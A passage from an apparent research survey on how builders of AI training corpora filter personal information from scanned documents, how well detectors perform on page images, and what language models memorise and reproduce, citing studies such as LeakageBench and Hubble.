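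The prompt has a model judge from a page image whether the document is intended for public release and whether it contains personal information. Names, email addresses and phone numbers count as identifiers. Addresses, birth dates, religion, jobs, schooling, locations and health count as personal information only if they appear with an identifier. Tax numbers, card and bank account numbers, and biometric data such as fingerprints always count. The table applies these instructions to invented examples.

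| On the page | Personal information? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Present: R. Haddow, L. Orrick" | No | Names with no other detail |
| "Burns to both hands" | No | Health detail without an identifier |
| "L. Orrick, burns to both hands" | Yes | Health detail beside a name |
| "Pay into account 30418822" | Yes | Bank numbers always count |
| "Date of birth: ________" | No | Only completed fields of a form count |
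| "CV attached" | No | The CV itself is not on this page |

The prompt sensibly avoids flagging every page that has a name on it by considering names together with other information, as NIST's guide does in its credit score example. A detector such as Presidio marks each name separately, and the user must decide whether it matters.

The prompt's wording leaves some gaps, though. Followed strictly, it would let through a list of names and mobile numbers, because the list contains only identifiers and none of the accompanying details the prompt requires. Subramani and colleagues found many such lists in C4. A capable model might flag one anyway, but only by departing from the prompt.

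The prompt also covers only one page at a time. Suppose the first page of a hospital file has only the name Lena Orrick and the word "Confidential", and the second describes "the patient's" burns without naming her. Neither page counts as containing personal information, but anyone who reads both learns about Orrick's burns. This does limited harm in olmOCR-mix, because the team took at most three random pages from each PDF, but a corpus for language models joins the pages into one text. The prompt also counts a health detail only if there is a name, email address or phone number, so it misses people who can be identified through a date, a place and an employer.

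Poznanski and colleagues used the same detection method for a benchmark of about 1,400 PDFs, removing documents that contained personal information and were not meant for the public. They give no removal rate for either dataset. The number of web pages in olmOCR-mix fell from 249,332 in the first version of the paper to 240,940 in the later one, but they don't explain the drop, so we can't tell from it how many pages the filter removed.

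Poznanski and colleagues also dropped fillable forms, presumably PDFs with interactive fields, which may have removed some private documents before the model processed them. The filter would miss a form that someone completed by hand in 1975 and scanned decades later, because the scan has no such fields. The dataset also had relatively few private papers to begin with. In a sample of 707 pages, 55.9% were academic, 11.2% came from brochures and 10.2% were legal.

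### Invented phone numbers

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 2 trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text in many languages, including some 880 billion tokens from digitised books and newspapers. The builders used Presidio to find phone numbers, email addresses, IBANs, IP addresses and web addresses, and replaced them with fictitious but realistic values.

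They suggest that a model might learn less well from text in which phone numbers have been deleted, partly masked or replaced with a tag, because each of these changes the format of the text. The model might also have trouble later when a user gives it a document with a real phone number. This is plausible, and an invented number does preserve the format. But they report no experiment comparing models trained on invented values with models trained on tags, and the small comparisons described earlier, on medical extraction, found almost no difference.

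Langlais and colleagues publish a detection rate for phone numbers, which the other builders do not. With its standard settings, Presidio detected only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because the numbers came in so many formats. Langlais and colleagues raised this to 85% by writing additional patterns. They do not say how many other numbers, such as catalogue or patent numbers, the new patterns replaced by mistake. There could be many, since the corpus includes 200 billion tokens from the US patent office.

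The bigger limitation is that the list of types omits names, postal addresses, birth dates and national identity numbers. If Pell's letter were in Common Corpus, the filter might replace Ron Haddow's phone number with an invented one, but Pell's name, street, policy number and injury would remain. Presidio can detect US Social Security numbers, and performed well at this in the tests that Larson and Leach report, but Common Corpus does not list them among the types it replaces. The corpus includes American court opinions and federal filings, where such numbers could well appear.

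Replacing web addresses with invented ones seems a strange choice for a corpus with 281 billion tokens of scientific text. The address of a public dataset is rarely personal, and readers can't find the dataset from an invented address.

Segmentext, another of the project's tools, could have found more personal information. This model divides damaged text into parts such as titles, tables and dates, and has a label for contact details, which Langlais and colleagues say is especially useful for removing personal information. It might recognise the address block at the top of a letter even when OCR has broken the lines. However, they mention only Presidio and the added patterns when describing the privacy step.

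Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that none of their cleaning methods is fully accurate. But they also say they remove personally identifiable information and comply with even the strictest AI regulations, such as those in the European Union. A filter for five types of character string is weak support for that claim, because the European definition of personal data is so broad.

### Old books and free licences

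Common Corpus and Harvard's Institutional Books both select texts by copyright status, but copyright protects authors and publishers rather than the people they write about. Public-domain texts mention living people more often than one might expect, although these texts are often old and the people in very old ones are dead.

Langlais and colleagues count most authors' works as public domain 70 years after the author's death. Suppose a headmaster published a history of his school in 1952 that gave his pupils' names and illnesses, and died in 1954. The book entered the public domain at the start of 2025. A pupil who was nine in 1952 is 83 in 2026 and may still live in the same town. Works of the US federal government have no American copyright, so a federal report can be in the public domain on the day it appears.

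Langlais and colleagues write that their public-domain periodicals and books are at least 80 years old, but their list of sources includes German newspapers up to 1957, American ones up to 1963 and European ones up to 1990. Local newspapers print births, court cases and home addresses. A baby in a birth notice from 1963 is now 63, and most of the adults in a newspaper from 1990 are still alive.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, which Harvard's library scanned with Google from 2006 onwards. The team looked up each volume in the rights database of HathiTrust, a shared digital library, and released only those with no known copyright. They also analysed languages, topics, duplicates and OCR quality, and removed page numbers and running headers from many of the texts. They describe no search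 for personal information.

The corpus builders' statement on rights warns that privacy or publicity rights may restrict some uses, and makes it the user's "sole responsibility" to consider this and obtain any permission. They do not claim that the books' age removes these concerns. A user training a model on nearly a million books cannot realistically check the rights of each person mentioned and get permission where needed, so in practice the warning probably leads to no filtering.

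The risk is still much lower than with FinePDFs. About 60.5% of the wider collection is dated between 1820 and 1920, and a person born in 1920 would be 106 in 2026. The collection's roughly 34,600 volumes on medicine and 139,000 on law may describe many patients and litigants, but nearly all of them must be dead. Most of the volumes are also published books, which Olmo 3's rule would keep.

About 346,000 volumes, or 32% of the collection, have no usable date. These include periodicals, because the catalogue gives the years a periodical ran, not the year of each volume. Someone who wanted to exclude living people could remove everything dated after 1920 and everything undated, but would lose more than a third of the books.

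Open licences raise the same problem for more recent text. Langlais and colleagues describe the Common Pile, an English corpus of about 1 trillion tokens, as drawn from recent sources with clear licences, including web pages under Creative Commons licences. Such a licence gives the copyright holder's permission to reuse a text. A school can license its own writing in a newsletter, but it can't give permission on behalf of the pupils it names. Choosing licensed text therefore does little to protect privacy, and this text is too recent for its age to help, as it does with Harvard's books.

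### Smaller datasets and closed laboratories

Builders of small datasets can filter more carefully. *WordInferBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can edit Word documents, used GPT-5.2 to check both the text and the page images for the same eight types of personal information that OpenAI's Privacy Filter detects. Software then replaced each detail found in the text with a placeholder for its type.

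Checking the image as well should help catch stamps, signatures and letterheads that text extraction misses. The prompt also covers names only in "a private or personal context", so the model can ignore a novelist's name. But the eight types do not include health information, so mentions of Lena Orrick's burns and psychiatric admission would stay in the text.

Large corpora do not automatically receive such care, because each new model may simply inherit the filter already applied to its training data. EngGPT2, trained partly on FinePDFs in 2026, depends on that dataset's email and IP address filter for that part of its corpus.

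Outsiders can criticise these filters only because the builders described them. *Olmo 3* notes that leading open research on reinforcement learning relies on models whose developers release the parameters but not the pretraining data. Outsiders cannot inspect those models' corpora for personal information or repeat the filtering. They have even less to examine when a laboratory releases neither parameters nor data.

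OpenAI's published tests of its Privacy Filter are useful evidence of what the company can detect, but not of which training corpora it filtered, whether it masked details or removed documents, or how many scanned pages were included. A laboratory could publish those facts, and the error rate on a random sample, without releasing any of the text.

### The filters compared

Among these accounts, only Common Corpus gives an error rate, and only for phone numbers, one of the five types of personal information it replaces.

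| Corpus | Action | Types covered | Share affected | Error rate published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs | Replaces the detail | Email and IP addresses | Not given | No |
| Dolma (web pages) | Masks up to five matches, removes the page at six | Email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | 0.02% masked, 0.001% removed | No |
| Olmo 3 PDFs | Removes the document if its type is not meant for the public | Government IDs and logins; biographical, medical, location, employment and education details linked to a person | 4.9% removed | No |
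| olmOCR-mix-0225 | Removes private material | As for Olmo 3, plus financial and biometric details | Not given | No |
| Common Corpus | Replaces the detail with an invented value | Phone numbers, email addresses, IBANs, IP addresses, web addresses | Not given | For phone numbers only: finds 85% of texts that contain them |
| Institutional Books | No privacy filter described; selects by copyright status | None | None | Not applicable |

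## Tests of detectors on scanned pages

Most published tests of detectors use clean text. LeakageBench, a set of 500 marked business pages that Vijaya Kumar and colleagues published in September 2026, tests detectors on page images. By its rules, even the best systems left at least one critical detail (a direct identifier or linkage key) exposed on 96.8% of the pages that had any. The figure depends heavily on how precisely a system has to draw a box around each detail. That precision matters less for a training corpus, which contains text and no boxes.

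### The pages and the systems

The pages come from 291 documents in three public sources. An archive of old industry papers, which also holds the tobacco documents, supplied 113 pages. The rest are filings with the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator: 222 pages of invoices and forms for advertising, and 165 pages of emails, letters and mixed files.

Two of the researchers drew a tight box around every visible identifier and typed out its text. They split the pages between them and cross-checked 50, on which their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.979). They marked 11,954 identifiers, but nearly half are dates on the advertising forms. The 4,315 critical identifiers are more informative, and average 8.63 a page, with about 4 on an advertising form, 11 on an old industry paper and 13 on a page of emails or letters.

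Vijaya Kumar and colleagues tested 14 set-ups and trained none of them on the benchmark. Nine run OCR, search the text for personal information, and use the positions of the recognised words to draw boxes on the page. Seven of these use Amazon's Textract for OCR, so differences among their results come from later steps. The other five are vision-language models that take an image of the page and return boxes directly. In one of them, GPT-5.5 could also use a tool called Code Interpreter to crop and enlarge parts of the page.

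In the table, localisation F1 is the F1 score for the boxes, ignoring their labels. Critical leakage is the share of pages with critical identifiers on which the system missed at least one. The share missed is the average proportion of a page's critical identifiers that the system missed. A box counts if it overlaps the true one by at least 0.75, or at least 0.50 in the last column.

| System | OCR | Localisation F1 | Share missed | Critical leakage | Critical leakage at 0.50 |
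|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Tesseract | 0.137 | 83.9% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Presidio with GLiNER | Textract | 0.248 | 80.5% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| GLiNER-base | Textract | 0.216 | 78.5% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| GLiNER multi-PII | Textract | 0.245 | 77.2% | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | Textract | 0.288 | 76.7% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| GLiNER2 | Textract | 0.156 | 82.7% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| Amazon Comprehend | Textract | 0.304 | 66.1% | 96.8% | 90.1% |
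| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Textract | 0.164 | 81.3% | 99.0% | 96.4% |
| Google DLP | Google's own | 0.076 | 97.8% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 0.073 | 93.5% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | None | 0.012 | 99.0% | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.044 | 93.9% | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.090 | 86.0% | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | None | 0.249 | 65.6% | 96.8% | 77.5% |

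The detectors missed several identifiers on most unsafe pages. Amazon Comprehend, which had the best F1 score, missed an average of 5.3 critical identifiers on pages where it missed any.

Some of these failures have little to do with reading the page. Presidio, Comprehend and Google's service have no label for any kind of linkage key, so every page with an invoice or policy number counts against them. But the three GLiNER models whose label lists included every type still missed something on more than 96% of the pages with linkage keys. Other failures come from badly formed answers, which the benchmark treats as if the system had found nothing. Qwen3-VL returned them for a third of the pages, InternVL3 for nearly half, and the Privacy Filter pipeline for a fifth.

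In the leakage columns, Dorothy Pell's policy number also counts as leaked if a system boxes it but labels it a case number, although the box would hide it just as well. Ignoring the labels reduces the lowest critical leakage only from 96.8% to 94.5%.

### Why page safety falls so fast

A page is clean only if the detector finds every identifier on it. If it finds each one with probability *r*, and the page has *n* identifiers that it finds or misses independently of one another, then

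P(clean page) = rⁿ.

The table applies this to the benchmark's averages.

| Recall | Advertising form (4.03) | Average page (8.63) | Emails and letters (13.15) | Average page, all identifiers (23.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 79% |
| 95% | 81% | 64% | 51% | 29% |
| 90% | 65% | 40% | 25% | 8% |

A detector with 95% recall would look excellent in most comparisons, but it would miss at least one identifier on more than a third of average pages. It would need 99.4% recall to remove every identifier from 95% of such pages. In the test that Larson and Leach report, Presidio found 97% of Social Security numbers. That recall would fully clean about 77% of pages if it held for every type of identifier, but it doesn't.

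A detector is more likely to miss an identifier in a multi-page document than on a single page. Ten average pages contain about 86 critical identifiers, and a detector with 99% recall has a 42% chance of finding them all.

Real misses are not independent, so the number of clean pages, those with no missed identifiers, can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the identifiers on 100 pages with nine identifiers each, leaving 90 misses. The formula, which assumes independence, predicts 39 clean pages. If all the misses fall on ten pages that are too faint to read, 90 pages are clean. If the detector instead misses one identifier on each of 90 pages, only ten are clean. This second pattern is likely in a stack of invoices if the detector has no label for invoice numbers.

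Repeated names also break the assumption that misses are independent, because a detector that recognises "Pell" in the address block is more likely to recognise it in the greeting too.

The formula also uses the average number of identifiers for every page, but some pages have only one or two and are much easier to clean. Comprehend found an average of 34% of the critical identifiers on a page. If every page had 8.63 of them and misses were independent, fewer than one page in 10,000 would be clean. The actual figure was 3.2%, and those pages probably had few identifiers.

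### Boxes that cover a name and still fail

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0.

Suppose Pell's name takes up 120 by 20 pixels on the scan, and a system draws a box around it with a margin of 8 pixels on each side and 4 pixels above and below. The box hides the whole name, but its overlap score is 2,400 / 3,808, or 0.63, so it counts as a leak at the 0.75 threshold. Now suppose a box over the clerk's typed number, 555-0142, is the right height but covers only the first six of the eight characters. It scores 0.75 and passes, although the last two digits are still visible.

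An overlap threshold can reject boxes that protect privacy and accept boxes that don't. A loose box around a name is harmless for privacy, though it may hide a neighbouring word. A threshold of 0.50 accepts this box, but also accepts one that covers only half a name.

Lowering the threshold to 0.50 reduces critical leakage for the best system, GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter, from 96.8% to 77.5% and raises its localisation F1 from 0.249 to 0.614. For most other systems, critical leakage falls by only a few points and stays above 90%. At a threshold of 0.95, every system leaks on at least 99.8% of pages.

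The causes of the remaining misses weaken the headline result further. When labels are ignored, GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter missed 2,549 critical identifiers at the 0.75 threshold. In 98.9% of these cases, it drew a box that touched the identifier but overlapped it too little. It drew no box there in only 0.9% of cases, or about 23 identifiers, which can affect at most about 23 of the 500 pages (under 5%).

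The other 95% were not necessarily safe. On a crowded page, a badly placed box for one line can touch an identifier on the next, so a touching box doesn't prove that the model noticed the identifier. The benchmark also checks the text a model reports only where the box already matches. Still, the 96.8% seems to reflect badly placed boxes much more than a failure to recognise personal information.

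Training may improve how accurately a detector locates text on the page. Zhao trained a detector on synthetic screenshots of shopping websites and compared it with Tesseract and Presidio on the pages of a company that was not in the training data. At an overlap of 0.50, the trained detector had a mean average precision of 0.753, compared with 0.183 for Tesseract and Presidio. A larger version reached 0.842. But screenshots are much cleaner than scans. Zhao also used a single class for all marked text, including product descriptions, so the result is little evidence of whether such a detector can tell a customer's name from a product name.

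The benchmark also defines an unsafe page broadly. Its instructions to annotators cover any postal address or telephone number, with no exception for businesses. The 222 advertising pages have 226 addresses and 205 phone numbers, many of which probably belong to broadcasters and agencies. A page that exposes only a television station's switchboard number counts the same as one that exposes a claimant's home address. Larson and colleagues would have treated these two pages differently in their inspection of the tobacco papers.

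### What carries over to training text

Someone who redacts an image has to hide even the names that OCR can't read, because people may still be able to read them. A corpus builder who keeps only the text doesn't have this problem.

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues measured text recognition separately on the 4,280 critical identifiers for which they had a usable transcription. Textract failed to reproduce 623 of them (14.6%) and Tesseract 765 (17.9%). These failures are a major source of leaks in the image test, but none of the affected identifiers would enter a corpus intact.

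However, many identifiers would enter the corpus with OCR errors. For 262 of Textract's failures and 350 of Tesseract's, the OCR output contained something at least 80% similar to the real value. If "14 Tanner Row" becomes "l4 Tanner Rcw", a person can still find the house. Presidio failed to box 89% of these partly misread values properly, compared with 79% of all critical identifiers. For Comprehend, the figures were 62% and 58%. Misreading therefore seems to make a miss somewhat more likely, though both systems also did badly with correctly read values.

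*AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) reports a small test of a tool that hides identifying details in reports on computer attacks. In one PDF, the tool found 13 of 21 details and raised no false alarms. OCR errors caused five of the eight misses. OCR read the server name "servidor-web-01", in dark blue on a purple background, as "seryidor web 01". The tool no longer recognised the name, but anyone who knew the network would have.

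The causes of failure in LeakageBench also give a rough estimate of what the detectors would leave in text. Comprehend drew no box overlapping about 575 (16%) of the 3,657 critical identifiers that Textract read correctly. The share was about 43% for GLiNER multi-PII and about 21% for Presidio, which worked from Tesseract's text. A filter run on the same text would presumably miss at least these identifiers.

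The detector would miss more if some of the boxes fit badly because it found only part of a detail, such as "Pell" without "Dorothy". Others may fit badly because the detection ran on into the next words, which in text would hide the whole name and a little extra. The researchers didn't keep the records needed to tell these cases apart.

An average page has 7.3 correctly read critical identifiers, so if Comprehend missed only that 16%, the formula would give about 29% clean pages. That is far better than 3.2%, but even under this generous assumption, most pages would still enter the corpus with at least one name, address, contact detail or linkage key.

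### Recognising misread names

Studies of historical newspapers and archives have measured how much harder OCR errors make it to find names, though usually for the benefit of historians. *Named Entity Recognition and Classification on Historical Documents* (2021) describes a 2020 evaluation in which researchers grouped names by how badly OCR had damaged them. They measured the damage as the number of single-character changes needed to correct a name, adjusted for its length. A score as low as 0.1 could halve a system's performance.

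That is very little damage. One wrong letter gives a noise of 0.08 in "Dorothy Pell", counting the space, and 0.17 in "Haddow". The survey also mentions a layout error in which the software reads straight across two columns, which can split a name even if every letter is right.

Training on damaged text can help, but the benefit varies. *Data Centric Domain Adaptation for Historical Text with OCR Errors* (2021) added artificial recognition errors to the training text. On misread names and other entities, the system scored 0.835 in French but 0.462 in Dutch. All these systems are several years old, and a current language model would probably guess more of the damaged names correctly.

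Newer OCR also damages fewer names, though good overall accuracy can hide how many it does damage. Mariño and colleagues tested OCR systems on the Uruguayan archive and found that every system made more errors per character in names, dates and numbers than in the text as a whole. For DeepSeek-OCR, the error rate was 46% in names, dates and numbers and 24% in the whole text. Part of this gap comes from pages in columns, where a different reading order can count as an error.

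In the count of exact matches, which doesn't depend on reading order, people's names were harder to get right than place names. Chandra-OCR, a vision-language model, got 91% of place names exactly right but only 59% of people's names. A place name is usually a familiar word that a model can complete from context, while a surname may appear nowhere else. Oddly, Qwen 3.6 got only 59% of people's names exactly right when it reasoned before answering, compared with 85% when it didn't.

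Better OCR increases the privacy risk in a corpus by letting more names enter the text intact, but it also makes a detector more likely to recognise them. If a builder switches from Tesseract to a vision-language model but filters only email addresses, the additional intact names stay in the corpus.

### The same task on clean text

Tests on text that was never scanned show how much of the problem comes from the detectors. The best known, *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022), uses 1,268 court cases marked up for this purpose. Its scoring rule resembles the page-level measure but applies to each name or number separately. A name that appears four times in a judgment counts as protected only if the software masks all four mentions, because one unmasked mention is enough to identify the person.

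Presidio's recall was 71% by the usual method of counting, but it fully protected only 46% of direct identifiers because it missed every court case number. Anyone can look up a case number to find the applicant. A general named-entity model protected 94% of direct identifiers, largely because its category for numbers happened to cover case numbers, but more than half of what it masked did not need masking.

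A third model, which Pilán and colleagues trained on court cases from the same collection, protected all the direct identifiers in the test set and 92% of the contextual ones. On Wikipedia biographies, it protected 99.9% of direct identifiers. So on clean text, an inexpensive model can protect nearly all direct identifiers if people have labelled enough training examples. LeakageBench has no equivalent result because the researchers didn't train any of the systems on its pages.

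Contextual details are harder even for people, who disagree about which ones matter. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 text documents, about half of them based on real ones and many extracted from PDFs. It separates details that should always be removed from those that depend on the context. The 85 people in the study redacted 89.4% of the details that should always be removed, 47.7% of the contextual details, and 5.9% of the text that should stay. Some people removed all the contextual details and others hardly any.

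Many of the participants started from partly redacted text, so their 89.4% recall may be too high an estimate for unaided work. Even at that recall, a detector would leave only about 38% of LeakageBench's average pages clean. An ordinary reader would therefore fail the page-level test most of the time, and a builder who needs clean pages would have to require higher recall than human readers achieve.

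Brynjólfsson and colleagues score systems from 0 to 1 and penalise masking too much. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, and the participants' combined choices scored 0.77. OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.64. In LeakageBench, however, GPT-5.4 had nearly the worst localisation F1, at 0.044. The two scores measure different things, but the contrast again suggests that placing boxes was the main difficulty.

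Large models also seem better at recognising incomplete details. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated documents in 25 languages that included shortened forms such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of these, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%. On the most sensitive types, such as religion, health and birth dates, Presidio found 7% and Claude 77%. Deliberate abbreviations are tidier than misread names, so these results are only indirect evidence about scans.

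Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because the benchmarks define personal information differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a popular synthetic dataset under stricter definitions. For five types, including passport and card numbers, they dropped between 59% and 86% of the original examples. One was a request for someone to bring their "YV9022888", which the dataset marked as a passport number although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A detector that ignored this code would lose recall only with the original labels.

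### Results for newer models

As of December 2026, GPT-5.5 appears to be the newest model with a published LeakageBench result, and several more capable models have come out since. At an overlap of 0.50, critical leakage fell from 95.3% for GPT-5.4 to 90.7% for GPT-5.5, and to 77.5% with Code Interpreter. A newer model with similar tools could well do much better.

Some newer detectors have results only on text, not on scanned pages. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a version of GLiNER2 specialised for personal information, had a recall of 0.722 on legal text and 0.681 on medical text. At a recall of 0.722, only about 6% of average LeakageBench pages would be free of personal information after removal, even with perfect OCR.

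The detector that Hsu and Berlin released in October 2026 has only 141 million parameters and covers 12 types of number and contact detail. When they set each system to raise few false alarms, it had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons with the benchmarks' original labels, and in 11 with Hsu and Berlin's own labels. It flags a card number that fails the checksum if the context is clear. This should help with scans that have misread digits, but they did not test it on such scans. It doesn't look for names or postal addresses, so it would leave "Dorothy Pell, 14 Tanner Row" in the text.

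Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores for finding personal information on scanned pages. The Uruguayan tests used Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 only for OCR. Hsu and Berlin used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 only to judge disputed labels. On the synthetic dataset, they chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases, respectively.

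## What trained models memorise and give back

Even the best detectors would leave some names and numbers in a large corpus. Training on that corpus adjusts the model's parameters slightly for each passage rather than storing a copy of the text. Nobody can recover most of the passages from the trained model, but it reproduces a few word for word, sometimes with a person's details in them.

### Extraction, membership and association

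Suppose a model has trained on Dorothy Pell's letter. A researcher can test what it retained in three ways, and the results can differ.

**Extraction** means getting the model to produce a string from the letter, such as "TM-204471". A researcher can give the model the letter's opening lines and check whether it continues them correctly, or use unrelated prompts and search the output for text from the training data. The first method usually works better, but it requires having the letter.

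**Membership inference** means working out whether the letter was in the training set. The researcher already has the text and checks whether the model assigns it an unusually high probability. Membership in a web corpus reveals little about Pell. It would reveal much more if a hospital had trained the model only on notes about cancer patients.

**Association** means connecting a named person to a detail, such as "Dorothy Pell" to her street or her injury. This is the most direct harm to Pell. A model could fail to make this connection and still be open to extraction, for example if it continues the letter correctly but gives nothing useful when prompted with only her name.

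A model can answer correctly without having memorised the answer. For example, it can often infer someone's nationality from their name. Careful studies therefore compare the model with one that wasn't trained on the text.

### Early results: size, repetition and prompt length

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Later papers cite this work as evidence that language models can reproduce personal information. Further studies, including one by the same group and one by Kandpal and colleagues, examined what makes this more likely. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists the main factors as model size, how many times the text is repeated in the training data, and the length of the context in the prompt.

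Kandpal and colleagues found that when a passage had twice as many copies in the training data, models reproduced it more than twice as often. They therefore recommended deduplication as a privacy measure.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European Court of Human Rights cases, emails from the energy company Enron, and online reviews of healthcare providers. They generated about 4 million tokens from each model with empty prompts, so the attack required no knowledge of the data. To avoid counting famous names, they excluded anything that the public version of GPT-2 also produced.

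The test was repeated on models trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The table gives the results for a model with 774 million parameters. Recall is the share of the personal details in the training data that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the personal details in its output that were in the training data.

| Training data | Recall, ordinary training | Recall, private training | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, private training |
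|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 29.6% | 2.9% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 35.4% | 11.6% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

The often-quoted 3% leakage under differential privacy comes from the court cases. On the healthcare reviews, private training only halved the leakage. Some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, since a model that has learned to write court cases will produce plausible names and dates, and a few of them will be right. At a precision of 3%, an attacker would also have trouble telling the real details from the invented ones.

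Model size mattered a lot for the court cases. The smallest GPT-2 produced 1,474 of the details, while the 774-million-parameter model produced 3,560, of which 1,231 were also produced by the smallest model. For the Enron emails, recall rose only from 6.3% to 7.2%.

Lukas and colleagues found that fine-tuned models leaked personal details roughly in proportion to how often the details occurred in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues found a stronger effect of repetition, perhaps because they studied arbitrary passages and models trained from scratch.

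Private training is also weaker at protecting the people a record describes than the person who contributed it, which matters for archives. If a claims clerk, a doctor and a lawyer each wrote a letter about Pell's injury, limiting the influence of each letter would not necessarily hide the injury, because all three mention it.

Removing personal details before training, which Lukas and colleagues call scrubbing, reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. They cite a detector for clinical text that found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. In their tests, scrubbing worsened the models' text prediction about as much as private training did. The researchers used automatic detectors to identify personal details in the training data and the output, so their counts omit anything the detectors can't recognise. A name garbled in scanning could leak without being counted.

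### The Hubble models and their planted biographies

When a model reproduces a passage that occurs many times on the web, it is hard to tell whether the cause was repetition or the passage being easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by planting texts in the training data and randomising how often each one appeared.

The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they trained one model with the planted texts and one without. Each planted text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some smaller sets used fewer of these levels. To keep these counts accurate, the researchers deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts. The planted texts made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

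Some of these texts were biographies of invented people. Each gave a name followed by a nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and random identification code. To test association, the researchers varied how much of the biography the attacker already knew. The model had to either choose the missing detail from a list, usually of ten candidates, or write it out.

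When the attacker knew most of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens chose the missing detail almost perfectly after only 16 copies of the biography had appeared in its training data. When the attacker knew only the name, accuracy was much lower. The model is therefore more dangerous when used by someone who already has most of a document than by someone who has only a name. But part of the success with nationalities was guesswork, because models that were not trained on the biographies also did fairly well.

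The type of detail made a surprising difference:

- Email addresses were easy to get. The researchers made the wrong candidates look very similar to the right one, but the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens still chose correctly for 86% of the heavily repeated biographies.
- Occupations were hard. When the attacker knew only the name and nationality, accuracy stayed below 50% even with many copies.
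- Identification codes came out when the prompt contained the whole preceding biography, but not when it had only the name. In that case the models continued with a generic statement.

A policy number resembles the identification code. If a model had memorised Pell's letter, it might give her policy number when prompted with the paragraph before it, but nothing useful when prompted with her name. The possible failure of the name prompt is weak reassurance, though, because Wei and colleagues describe all their tests as lower bounds, and a better prompt might have worked.

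They also trained models on differently worded versions of each biography. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did better when given only a name than the one trained on identical copies. Case files often repeat the same facts in a form, a letter and a doctor's report. Removing duplicate pages would leave all three, and the varied wording might make the facts easier to retrieve.

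The models could also link people to things that no text stated about them. Wei and colleagues planted chat logs written by people playing a character, but left out the character descriptions. Given a description, the largest model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right username from ten in up to 34% of cases for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When given a username and asked to pick the description, it did about as well as chance.

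### How many copies are too many?

The same planted texts were harder to extract from models trained on 500 billion tokens than from models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive data with more text.

If memorisation depended only on a text's relative frequency, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 480 copies in the 3 trillion tokens of FinePDFs, and few private letters have that many. But Wei and colleagues tested only two corpus sizes, and they found that larger models memorise text with fewer copies. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, and many models are far bigger, so the threshold could be much lower than 480.

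Dilution also affects one person differently from the public. Adding another million scanned files makes Pell's letter a smaller part of the corpus, but it may add thousands of other people's letters.

The membership tests show most clearly that a text appearing only once in the training data leaves little trace in the model. The table gives the best result among four standard methods on the biographies, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The score, AUC, is the probability that a method ranks a text from the training set above one that was not in it, so guessing scores 0.5.

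| Copies in the training data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AUC | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With one copy, the test is right about 57 times in 100. This protects Pell from someone who wants to know whether her letter was in the corpus, but it also means she could not use such a test to prove that it was.

In models with 1 billion parameters, planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training had left no measurable trace by the end, while those from the last quarter were easier to extract than those spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training. But developers may have reasons to use PDFs late. The Allen Institute uses its long PDFs to teach Olmo 3 to handle long inputs, which developers usually do late in training.

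Deleting someone's details from a trained model worked poorly. The researchers tried three "unlearning" methods on half of the biographies that appeared 256 times, aiming to leave the other half unaffected. Every method also damaged what the model retained of the other half, and none made the model equivalent to one never trained on the deleted biographies.

### When one person's data exposes another's

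The Hubble experiments treat each planted text separately. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that adding or removing one person's details can also change whether a model memorises another person's.

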